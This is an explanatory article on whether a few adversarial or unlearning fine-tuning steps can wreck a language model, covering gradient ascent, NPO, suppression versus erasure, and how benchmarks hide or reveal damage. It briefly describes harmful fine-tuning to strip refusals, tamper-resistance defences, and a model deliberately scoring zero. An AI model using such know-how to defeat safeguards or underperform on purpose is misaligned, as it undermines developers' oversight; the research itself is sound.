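# Do a few adversarial fine-tuning steps remove all of a language model's capabilities? Experiments, benchmarks and recovery

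## What would it mean to remove all of a model's capabilities?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its capabilities, from arithmetic to translation, depend on billions of numbers set during training. Further training, known as fine-tuning, changes those numbers. Developers use it to improve a model or fit it to a job, but it can also do damage. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that a neural network can lose old skills while it learns new material, which they call catastrophic forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) lists reports of it in models from image classifiers to current language models. A more extreme question is whether a few updates, chosen to do harm, can remove all of a model's capabilities.

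One well-documented case comes close to removing all of a model's capabilities. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then tried to make it forget ten of these authors by running the training rule in reverse on 200 question-answer pairs. They went through the pairs ten times, using 32 per update, or about 60 to 70 updates in total. During this training, the model's score on the material it was meant to keep dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. They note that models treated this way tend to repeat words. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report that the reversed rule ruins a model "within tens of steps".

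Zhang and colleagues were studying unlearning, not trying to break a model. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest, for instance after a privacy or copyright complaint. The question matters there because a publisher who wants one book removed does not want a ruined model. Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found that the choice of training text that most fully stopped models from reciting songs and books also damaged material that nobody had asked to remove and, in some models, general ability. The question also matters after sabotage. If an intruder alters a company's only copy of a model, the company needs to know whether it faces a short repair or a new training run. Finally, some proposed defences are designed to make a model useless when somebody fine-tunes it for harm, which protects nobody if the attacker can easily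 undo the collapse.

### What a training update changes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The adjustable numbers behind these probabilities are the model's weights, written together as θ. Training compares the probabilities with a real text and computes the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

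Here T is the number of tokens in the text and x_t is the token at position t. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. With a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. The loss is zero for perfect prediction and has no upper limit.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. An optimizer step is one update of the weights, computed from one batch of examples. In its simplest form it moves the weights against the slopes:

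$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The factor η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Zhang and colleagues used 0.00001 (1e-5). Ten steps at 1e-4 can move the weights roughly as far as a hundred at 1e-5, so a step count means little without the learning rate. Papers often give only the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The number of steps is then the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. "Few-step" means one to about a hundred steps.

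Gradient ascent replaces the minus sign in the gradient descent update with a plus, so the loss on the chosen text rises and the model predicts it worse. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) describes this as reverting the change that ordinary training made. The analogy is loose because, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out, a model's final weights depend on the whole path of its training, so raising the loss on one text does not retrace the steps by which the model learned it.

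Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each large matrix it adapts, then adds their product to the large matrix. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. If the added matrices are stored in a separate file, deleting them restores the original model. Any other damage can also be undone if a clean copy of the weights survives. Recovery is harder for someone who has only the damaged version.

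### Training to destroy and training for harm

Adversarial fine-tuning covers two activities with different effects on a model. One is destructive fine-tuning, which tries to remove the ability itself, for example by running gradient ascent on ordinary text or training the model on wrong answers. It succeeds if the model stops working. Unlearning by gradient ascent uses the same operation for a better purpose, so cases where it accidentally damages a model are useful evidence here.

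Harmful fine-tuning aims to change a model's behaviour. The attacker trains the model on dangerous requests paired with compliant answers so that it stops refusing. The loss goes down, as in normal training. The attacker wants the model to stay competent so that its answers are useful, and any decline in general ability is a side effect. Defenders can try to make that side effect large. *SDD* (2025) describes training a model in advance to meet harmful instructions with unrelated but well-written answers, so that an attacker who makes those answers less likely also makes the model's answers worse in general.

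A result about one activity therefore transfers poorly to the other. Sixty steps of gradient ascent wreck a chat model, but this gives little reason to expect the same from sixty steps of training on harmful answers.

### Three claims in one sentence

A capability is what a model can do on a type of task under some reasonable prompt, or after brief training. A test score records what it did once, with one prompt and one way of marking. The sentence "a few steps removed all of the model's capabilities" runs several claims together:

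- Scores fell on the tests that somebody ran.
- Performance fell on every kind of task.
- Nobody can restore the abilities cheaply.

The claim about test scores is the easiest to support, but the score that fell to zero for Zhang and colleagues is a composite called model utility. Yin and colleagues describe it as the harmonic mean of nine measurements, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A model with zero utility could therefore still have some ability on the other eight. A general failure is still likely, because the model also produced gibberish.

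It is harder to establish whether performance has fallen on every kind of task, because one test can show a drop that another misses. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 after successive rounds of unlearning. With one method, Gradient Difference, the score on MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation out of ten, fell from 8.03 after the fourth round to 4.94 after the fifth. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, stayed stable, so MMLU alone would not have revealed the damage. Each round is a whole unlearning job rather than an optimizer step, so this result doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning can degrade a model.

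A model can also have a very high loss on some text and still write readable answers. Yao and colleagues ran gradient ascent on harmful text with OPT-1.3B, a small model. After about 200 batches, the loss on that text had passed 60, the value for a model that gives each correct token a probability of about one in 10^26. The model still wrote readable harmful answers. Its answers to harmful questions became entirely blank only after about 1,000 batches, which is far more than a few steps. By then it was also failing on ordinary questions. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated a heading that introduces an answer but never gave one.

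A model that writes the same heading in reply to everything cannot pass any test that needs a written reply, so such output is stronger evidence of a broad failure than a low score on any single exam. Broken output should be kept separate from wrong output, as in the marking instructions of *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), which count loops, garbled symbols and word salad as gibberish, but not a coherent false answer. A model can lose a great deal of knowledge and stay fluent, and it can also produce a loop for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. The claim about restoring abilities therefore needs its own experiment. Researchers have to try other prompts on the damaged model or train it briefly, then compare how much work recovery takes with how much it takes to teach the same thing to a model that never knew it.

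### Suppression and erasure

An ability is suppressed if it is absent from a model's output but a little training can restore it, and erased if restoring it takes as much training as learning it from scratch. Suppression and erasure can produce the same test results, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* argues that accuracy measured at a single point in training cannot tell them apart.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an example of suppression. After unlearning, a model no longer answered properly when asked for the full name of an invented author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. But when given the opening of the answer, up to the word before the name, it produced the right name in most cases, with a leakage score of 0.9, at every stage of the unlearning run. The model had mostly lost the ability to produce the answer's wording, but it still held the fact. The unlearning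 was targeted and the model otherwise worked, so this result does not show what remains in a model that has collapsed altogether.

Three papers give reasons to expect something similar elsewhere. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, attribute many drops in performance to lost task alignment, roughly the link between a model's knowledge and the task that requires it. They find that the earliest steps of training on a new task can break this link, which matters for any few-step result. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that block old knowledge with new knowledge picked up during unlearning. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes the argument in terms of information. What an observer can learn from the output depends on the decoder, the part of the model that turns internal states into tokens, and training can make the decoder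 insensitive to a piece of knowledge. How much of that knowledge the internal states still carry depends on the rest of the network, so its absence from the output puts no limit on how much remains.

Papers define removal differently, and the choice of definition can reverse a paper's conclusion. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning would restore part of it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, treat recovery through minimal fine-tuning as a sign that the information was only suppressed. This stricter definition suits the question better, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them. However, *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, notes that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee, and that some methods openly aim only for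 suppression.

### Four regimes of forgetting

Xu and colleagues turn these distinctions into a two-by-two classification. It compares the forget set, the data whose influence should go, with the retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same. Let E be a performance score such as accuracy. They compute two differences for each set:

$$\Delta_u = E(\text{original}) - E(\text{unlearned}), \qquad \Delta_r = E(\text{original}) - E(\text{relearned})$$

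The relearned model is the unlearned model after brief further training. Forgetting is catastrophic if Δ_u is large on both the forget and retain sets, and non-catastrophic if Δ_u stays near zero on the retain set. It is reversible if Δ_r on the forget set returns to about zero, and irreversible if a large gap remains.

| Regime | What the tests show | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | Only the forget-set score falls, and relearning restores it | Someone removes one book's catalogue card; the book is still on its shelf |
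| Reversible, catastrophic | Scores fall on both sets, and relearning restores them | Someone shuffles the whole catalogue; readers find nothing, though every book is in place |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Only the forget-set score falls, and it stays down | Someone burns one book |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Scores fall on both sets and stay down | The library burns down |

Unlearning aims to erase specific knowledge from a model, and removing all of a model's capabilities would mean erasing everything it has learned. A model that still held its knowledge but could not access it would do just as badly when tested. Xu and colleagues found both kinds of catastrophic forgetting in their experiments with Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights.

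Their definition has limits when applied to a claim about all capabilities. They measure reversibility on the forget set, so a model that recovered that material but remained poor at everything else would still count as reversible. They also don't specify how large a drop in performance has to be, and they concede that precise thresholds are hard to set. The most important limit is that they match the relearning data in size to the forget set, so "irreversible" means that this much training did not restore performance. More data might restore it, but at some point the extra training would amount to teaching the model all over again.

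## Why can a few training steps wreck a model?

Gradient ascent undoes training faster than the original training progressed. Ordinary training slows down as the loss nears its minimum of zero, but the loss has no maximum, so gradient ascent can keep raising it.

### A loss with no ceiling

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, so the loss on a correct token c can be written in terms of logits:

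$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating the loss gives a slope for each logit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = -(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq c)$$

Ordinary training moves against these slopes, so it pushes the correct token's logit up with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) tracks how each training example changes a model's predictions and describes the same effect, in which an example changes the model less when the model already predicts it well.

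Gradient ascent pushes the same logit down. The push is again only 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, but it grows to 0.5 as the probability drops to 0.5, and to 0.99 as it drops to 0.01. It then stays close to 1 for as long as training continues, even after the model has stopped predicting the text. This is how the loss could pass 60 in Yao and colleagues' OPT-1.3B run.

Zhang and colleagues use a linear classifier to show what this does to the weights. The classifier multiplies a list of input features x by one list of weights per class, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The slope for the correct class's weights has size (1 − p)x, where p is the probability the classifier gives that class. Once p is close to zero, the slope stays close to x, so every further step moves the weights by about the same amount in the same direction. A hundred steps then move them about ten times as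 far as ten.

They also prove a version of this for a linear two-class model, assuming that there are no more examples to forget than features and that those examples have little in common. The distance from the starting weights then grows in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps. A language model is far from linear, so the proof explains the tendency but doesn't predict the step at which a real model breaks.

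### Putting a brake on the runaway

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negative preference optimization, or NPO. It compares the current probability of an unwanted answer with the probability that the original model gave it. If r is the current probability divided by the original one, the loss for one answer is:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\log\left(1 + r^{b}\right)$$

The number b sets how strongly the loss depends on the comparison. As r falls towards zero, so does the loss, which gives NPO the floor that gradient ascent lacks. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

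$$W = \frac{2r^{b}}{1+r^{b}}$$

At the start r is 1, so NPO's weight is 1 and it takes the same step as gradient ascent. When the answer has become a hundred times less likely, r is 0.01. Gradient ascent still has a weight of 1, while NPO's weight is about 0.77 with b = 0.1 and about 0.02 with b = 1. NPO is therefore close to gradient ascent when b is small, and Zhang and colleagues show that the two become identical as b approaches zero.

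The ratio r uses the probability of a whole answer, which falls much faster than the probability of any single token. If an answer has 50 tokens and each becomes 10% less likely, r is about 0.005. With b = 1, this small change per token is enough to make the weight small, whereas with b = 0.1 the weight is still about 0.74.

In the two-class model, NPO moves the weights by a distance that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model still drifts, but much more slowly than under gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with 128 trainable weights, run for 2,000 steps, though a simulation this small is useful only for comparing the methods. Under gradient ascent, predictions on the data to keep moved further and further from those of a model trained without the unwanted data, even when ordinary training on the data to keep was added. With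 the same added training, the gap levelled off under NPO.

Unlearning with a bounded loss can still wreck a model. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Zephyr-7B, a chat model, after various kinds of unlearning. On a test of world knowledge, the original model answered 1,591 questions correctly and the NPO version answered 53. The formula for the NPO loss shows that it approaches zero as the probability falls, although Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss growing without limit, like that of gradient ascent. A better explanation is that a bounded loss can still allow a large change in the weights before its gradient becomes small, especially when b is small.

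Gradient ascent can also stop before it does much harm. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used it to remove two invented authors, or 40 question-answer pairs, from Llama-2-7B, and the model's utility score fell only from 0.624 to 0.599. The paper proposes mixing in related text that the model should keep, so that each update no longer follows the direction that only raises the loss. Because gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, the danger grows with how far someone runs it, which depends on more than the number of steps.

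### How far ten steps can move a weight

Most fine-tuning does not use the simple update rule from the previous section. It uses Adam, or the closely related AdamW, which Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both chose. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's recent slopes and a running average v of their squares, and moves the weight by:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

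On the first step, m is the slope and √v is its absolute value, so the ratio is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by exactly the learning rate η. If later slopes keep the same sign and a similar size, the weight moves by about η each time. If they keep changing sign, they cancel in m but not in v, and the weight moves much less. Multiplying every slope by a thousand doesn't change how far the weight moves, which is why Zhang and colleagues call AdamW scale-invariant.

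When the gradient on a logit grows from 0.1 to 0.99, plain gradient ascent takes steps almost ten times as large, but Adam largely cancels the increase. With Adam, it matters more whether the gradients keep pointing the same way. In ordinary training, they shrink and start to point in different directions as the model fits its data. In gradient ascent, they can stay aligned, so each step can use the full learning rate. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes plain gradient descent, so neither its linear nor its logarithmic rate applies directly to their AdamW runs on Llama.

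A change to a weight is hard to interpret without knowing how large the weight is. If a layer adds up n inputs of size about 1, each multiplied by a weight of random sign, its output also has a size of about 1 when the weights are about 1/√n. Many models with seven billion weights have n = 4,096, which gives a typical weight of about 0.016. Trained weights vary widely around this figure, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

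Ten fine-tuning steps can adjust a weight matrix slightly or rewrite much of it, depending on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1e-5, ten steps can move a weight by about 0.0001, or 0.6% of its typical size. At 1e-3, they can move it by about 0.01, or 64%.

Changing a layer's weights by a small percentage can still change its output a lot. The gradient for each weight is the gradient at the output multiplied by that weight's input, so training on one example moves each weight in a direction set by the sign of its input. When the model sees the same example again, the effects of all 4,096 weight changes add up instead of cancelling. If every weight moves by 0.0001, the output can change by 0.4, compared with about 0.006 for random changes of the same size.

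| Run | Movement of one weight | Share of a typical weight | Largest change in an output of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at 1e-5 | 0.0001 | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| 60 to 70 steps, peak 1e-5, with warm-up and decay | 0.0003 | 2% | 1.3 |
| 10 steps at 1e-3 | 0.01 | 64% | 41 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the last column is an upper bound because a batch mixes examples whose effects partly cancel. The middle row uses Zhang and colleagues' schedule, which gradually raises the learning rate over the first pass through the data and then lowers it, roughly halving the total movement. That run turned a chat model's answers into gibberish, though by this estimate no weight moved by more than about 2% of its typical size.

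Xu and colleagues' runs on Yi-6B fit the idea that total movement matters, though they serve only for comparison because they are longer, with up to 100 unlearning requests in a row. If each request takes a similar number of steps, the learning rate times the number of requests is a rough measure of total movement. Accuracy on the forget set started at 78.9%. In four gradient-ascent runs where this product was 0.00018, 0.0003, 0.0005 and 0.003, it fell to 36.3%, 16.8%, 9.1% and zero. Accuracy on the retain set also fell further as the product rose. Six requests at 3e-5 did less damage than a hundred at 3e-6, so neither the learning rate nor the number of requests alone would have predicted the result.

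The product is a poorer guide when training also includes text to keep. With that text included, a hundred requests at 3e-6 left accuracy on the forget set almost unchanged at 78.8%, while a hundred at 5e-6 reduced it to 3.6%. Training on the text to keep seems to preserve accuracy up to some point and then abruptly fail to do so. Four settings are too few to show where that point lies or whether other models have one.

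### How damage to a few examples reaches everything else

The argument so far explains why a model can become very bad at predicting the chosen text, but not why forgetting ten authors should also damage its answers about geography.

One reason is that a model has no separate set of weights for each topic. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one training step on some other input as a product of three terms:

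$$\Delta \log \pi(x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y_u)$$

Here x_u is the training example, y_u is its answer, and x_o is any other input. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which for ordinary training is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct answer. K measures how similarly the logits for the two inputs depend on the weights. A converts the resulting change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. If K is close to zero, training on x_u barely changes the model's predictions for x_o.

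Their simplest example is a network that reads handwritten digits. Training it to label an image as a 4 also makes it slightly more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. For language models, they trained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights and Qwen1.5 models of up to 1.8 billion on 5,000 examples, four per step. Each pass through the data took 1,250 steps, so these are again longer runs. Early in training, the models assigned higher probability to the correct answers, to paraphrases of them and even to randomly generated English sentences. The probability of scrambled words fell from the start. Ordinary English sentences evidently have enough in common for training on one to affect the others.

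Because of the same overlap, making one text less likely can also make similar texts less likely. Ren and Sutherland also trained their models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer and lowers that of a rejected one. Paraphrases of the rejected answers became less likely too, although none appeared in the training data. Improving a model on one text can also make it worse on another, and developers of self-destructive models try to create this conflict between harmful data and general ability.

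### Probability piles up on a few tokens

Overlap accounts for only part of the damage in the DPO runs. Almost every answer that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including some that had little to do with the rejected ones. Probabilities must add up to one, so other outputs had to become more likely. They found that the lost probability went to the continuation that was already most likely, which they called the squeezing effect.

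Gradient ascent lowers the target token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the target's probability, and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. The most probable of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows one step for a vocabulary of four tokens, with a step size of 1.

| Case | Target token | The other three tokens |
|---|---|---|
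| Likely target, before | 0.90 | 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 |
| Likely target, after | 0.886 | 0.069, 0.034, 0.011 |
| Unlikely target, before | 0.01 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 |
| Unlikely target, after | 0.002 | 0.957, 0.028, 0.013 |

When the target token is likely, a training step lowers its probability a little and raises the probability of all the others. When the target is already unlikely, its probability can fall by almost nothing, and the most likely token gains probability from two tokens that the training didn't target. Both lose more than half of their probability in one step. Gradient ascent always reaches this second situation if it runs for long enough, because it keeps lowering the target's probability even after the target has become unlikely.

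Ren and Sutherland proved the effect for a simple classifier and measured it in language models. Over eight passes of DPO, the average log-probability of the models' own top choices rose from −113 to −63, while the other answers the researchers tracked became less likely. To test the explanation, they first trained a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The squeezing weakened. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's responses to those from the usual procedure 69% of the time, and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time.

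*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the analysis to gradient ascent in general and names unlearning as one of its uses. *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, extends it from single tokens to whole sequences. Lowering the probability of an unlikely sequence concentrates probability on the most likely one. This may explain loops, because a model generates text one token at a time and feeds each token back in as input. If one continuation dominates in most contexts, the model can return to it repeatedly.

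Gu and colleagues found this kind of concentration after unlearning. They measured the entropy of the first token of each reply, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. After gradient ascent or NPO, entropy dropped sharply and a few tokens had very large logits. The unlearned models often picked option E, "I don't know", in multiple-choice questions, but they picked E about as often when its text was replaced with a remark about the weather in California. When the "I don't know" option was moved randomly among the five positions, the NPO model chose it 19% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

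The squeezing effect should concentrate probability on tokens that were likely before the damage, but Gu and colleagues report that it sometimes concentrated on rare or irrelevant ones. The four-token calculation treats each prediction separately, whereas a real update changes weights shared across all contexts. Ren and Sutherland warn that the effect becomes more complicated in practice. The calculation is good evidence for why probability concentrates, but it doesn't reliably predict which token will receive it.

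### Shallow damage and deep damage

Two models can produce equally useless output even though one has changed far more inside. Xu and colleagues explain this by where the weights change. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and the final layer turns the result into logits. A small change near the end can rearrange the logits and ruin the model's accuracy while the earlier layers still compute much the same things as before. When changes occur throughout the stack, each layer works on input that earlier layers have already distorted.

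They model this with a plain chain of layers, in which the weights W of each layer become W + E after unlearning. Expanding the product gives terms with a single E, which capture the effect of changing one layer alone, and terms with two or more, which capture interactions between changes. The single-E terms dominate when every E is small, but the interaction terms dominate when the changes are large and widespread. A 2% increase in the signal at each of 32 layers multiplies it by 1.9 by the end, and a 10% increase multiplies it by 21. Real language models have shortcuts around their layers and rescale the signal as it passes, so they should compound errors less than the chain does.

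The measurements on Yi-6B support the distinction. Xu and colleagues recorded the activity inside each layer before and after a hundred gradient-ascent requests, and calculated how far its average had moved along the two main directions in which it normally varies. At a learning rate of 5e-6, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1% and the average shift was about 12. At 3e-5, accuracy fell to about zero and the shift was about 133. Accuracy was very low in both cases, but the shift was more than ten times as large at the higher rate, and only the model with the smaller shift recovered after brief further training.

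The averages come from four repetitions with different random seeds. The large shift varied a good deal, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 206, but even the lower end is well above 21, the upper end of the interval for the gentler run. The measurements don't show that damage near the output caused the milder collapse, because Xu and colleagues changed the learning rate rather than the choice of layers.

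### Does longer pretraining make a model easier to damage?

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Developers now continue it well past the point that earlier guidelines recommended, because the resulting models score better. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this extra pretraining can also make a model more sensitive to changes in its weights.

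Researchers trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code or question answering had the same effect. Up to a point, longer pretraining still gave a better fine-tuned model, because the model improved faster than it became fragile. Beyond that point, the fine-tuned model was worse than one with less pretraining. The point came earlier in pretraining when the disturbance to the weights was larger.

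The evidence from larger models is thinner. After fine-tuning, OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test if it had first trained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues did not see this drop in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be more robust, or OLMo-7B may just not have trained for long enough. OLMo-1B's scores began to fall at about 2,500 tokens per weight, and a model seven times its size would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach that ratio. Llama-3-8B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes fairly close to it.

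A drop of 3% after useful fine-tuning is far from a collapse, and Springer and colleagues tested noise and ordinary fine-tuning rather than gradient ascent. Larger disturbances exposed the fragility sooner, so destructive training might expose it sooner still, but their results don't show how many fewer steps it would take to ruin a heavily trained model.

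## Which benchmarks show the damage, and which hide it?

The same damaged model can keep most of its score on one benchmark and lose almost all of it on another. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), a defence that trains a model in advance so that later fine-tuning cannot restore dangerous knowledge. With the first released version of TAR, the model's score fell from 65.7% to 55.7% on MMLU and from 74.4% to 1.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The damage came from building the defence, not from a few-step attack, so these figures are evidence here only about the benchmarks.

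### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Chance level equals the vocabulary size, so a model that spread its probability evenly over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. Gradient ascent can push perplexity far higher. In Yao and colleagues' run, it passed 10^26 while the model still wrote readable answers.

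Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is sensitive to small changes, because every token of a text yields a measurement, but it is a poor substitute for scores on actual tasks. A few very bad predictions can dominate it. If one token in a hundred has a loss of 60 and the rest stay at 2, perplexity rises from 7.4 to 13, although 99% of the predictions are as good as before. Perplexity can also understate the damage, because the model is always given the true preceding words during the test, so its mistakes never accumulate as they do when it writes its own text.

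Some researchers instead use a second model to measure the perplexity of the damaged model's output. Qi and colleagues asked the TAR models 100 basic biology questions and measured GPT-2's perplexity on the replies. It was 3.8 for the original model and 16.4 for the second TAR version, which often wrote nonsense. Under another prompt format, however, it was 2.4 for the first TAR version and 5.8 for the original model. Repetition may explain the low value, since repeated text is easy to predict. Low perplexity can therefore mean that the output is either fluent or repetitive.

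### Multiple choice

MMLU has four-option questions on 57 subjects. ARC has school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Researchers often take the option the model finds most probable as its answer, without having it write one. They compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token for MMLU, and the probabilities of the four endings for HellaSwag.

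This method compares only the probabilities of the answer options. Suppose the correct letter has a probability of 0.00004, the other three have 0.00001 each, and nearly all the rest belongs to a fragment of computer code. The model is marked correct, though it would print the fragment if it wrote its own answer. Option scoring measures whether a model can still rank answers, which it can sometimes do even when it no longer writes coherent text.

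MMLU can also miss knowledge that a model has. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind models. The version with seven billion weights beat chance on MMLU only when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of its letter. The two smaller of the three versions also failed an artificial test that only required picking the option that contained a given token. They evidently struggled to connect an answer with its letter. A damaged model could lose the same skill and drop to 25%, the score expected from guessing, while keeping what it knows.

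A model that genuinely scores 25% on MMLU, which is chance level, can still have many abilities. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test at a time when most models scored close to chance and the largest GPT-3 beat it by almost 20 percentage points on average. Models that scored near chance in 2020 could still write readable English.

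A model that answers "A" to everything also gets about 25%, because the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the four letters. Gradient ascent can produce such a model if it concentrates probability on one letter. Moving the correct answers reveals the problem, because the model scores 100% if they are all at A and zero if they are all at B. Undamaged models also depend somewhat on answer position. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) found that shuffling the answers lowered every tested model's score. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use the same order both times, or average over several orders.

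*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses further controls that would suit damaged models. If the correct option ties with others for the highest score, it earns an equal share of the mark. Without this rule, software that picks the first tied option would make a model with no preference appear to always answer "A". The paper also pairs questions with the options of other questions. A model that uses the question should then score at chance, so any score clearly above chance must come from something else.

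### Counting from chance instead of zero

Since guessing earns 25% on a four-option test, raw scores understate the damage. A model that falls from 65% to 31% keeps 48% of its raw score. Its retained share R counts both scores from the chance level c:

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - c}{a_{\text{before}} - c} = \frac{31 - 25}{65 - 25} = 15\%$$

*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, corrects single scores similarly, using (a − c)/(1 − c). This gives 1 for a perfect score, 0 on average for guessing and a negative number for anything worse. The retained share is the ratio of two such values. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) makes the same correction because scores on tests with different numbers of options are not comparable without it. For instance, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives chance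 levels of 25% for MMLU and 20% for CommonsenseQA, which has five options. On CommonsenseQA, the same fall from 65% to 31% would leave a retained share of 24%.

Missing knowledge alone can't explain a score far below chance. A model that guessed on every question of a four-option test would get about 25%, and its chance of getting 100 questions all wrong is about three in ten trillion. A model could score 0% on purpose, but it would have to know the right answers to avoid them. Much more often, the marking program has found no answer because the output is garbled or blank, or because the model refused.

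GSM8K questions are not multiple choice, so guessing scores close to zero. An exact zero is still suspicious, because many of the answers are small whole numbers (the five solved examples that Qi and colleagues print have the answers 3, 40, 104, 15 and 7). A model that still put a number in the right place would probably get a few right by luck.

### Written answers with a checkable result

For GSM8K, Qi and colleagues gave the model five solved problems, each ending with a row of hash signs and the final number. They then checked what the model wrote after the hash signs in its own solution. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, supplies an unfinished Python function and runs the model's code against tests.

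One slip anywhere can spoil such an answer. If a model has a 1% risk of derailing at each token, a one-letter answer survives 99% of the time, a 100-token solution 37% and a 200-token solution 13%. Slight damage to every prediction can therefore barely affect MMLU and still ruin GSM8K. The scores of the first TAR version roughly follow this pattern:

| Test | What the model has to produce | Before | After | Retained share |
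|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Open-ended replies, rated from 1 to 10 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 79% |
| MMLU | A ranking of four letters | 65.7% | 55.7% | 75% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful and informative replies | 44.2% | 27.6% | 62% |
| MATH | Solutions to hard maths problems | 20.4% | 3.8% | 19% |
| HumanEval | Working code | 54.7% | 4.0% | 7% |
| GSM8K | Solutions to grade-school maths problems | 74.4% | 1.5% | 2% |

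The last column is calculated from Qi and colleagues' scores, using a floor of 25% for MMLU, 1 for MT-Bench and zero for the others. They ran each test with two prompt formats and reported the better result, so the low scores are not due to one poorly chosen format.

The raw output is more informative than the scores. The second TAR version begins its answer to a question about a woman who sells duck eggs with "Janet lays 16", then produces fragments of English, other languages and program code run together. The row of hash signs still appears, but another fragment follows it instead of a number. The reply counts as an arithmetic failure, though it provides almost no evidence about whether the model can do arithmetic.

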